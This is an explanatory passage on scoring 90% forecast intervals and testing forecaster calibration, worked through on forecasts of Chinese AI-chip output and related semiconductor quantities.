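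One common scoring rule for a 90% interval adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For quantities like these, it makes sense to measure the width and the distance in logarithms. If the 300,000 to 400,000 forecast for Huawei's 2025 output had been offered as a 90% interval, it would score about 14.4 against IDC's count of 812,000. An interval of 200,000 to 1 million would score 1.6 despite being much wider.

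A single result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Testing calibration takes many forecasts that resolve sooner. For 2027, these could include how many HBM wafers CXMT starts in June, the size of the 960DT's dies in the first teardown and SMIC's capital spending for the year. If only six of ten such intervals contain the outcome, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster with independent errors would do that badly only about 1% of the time.
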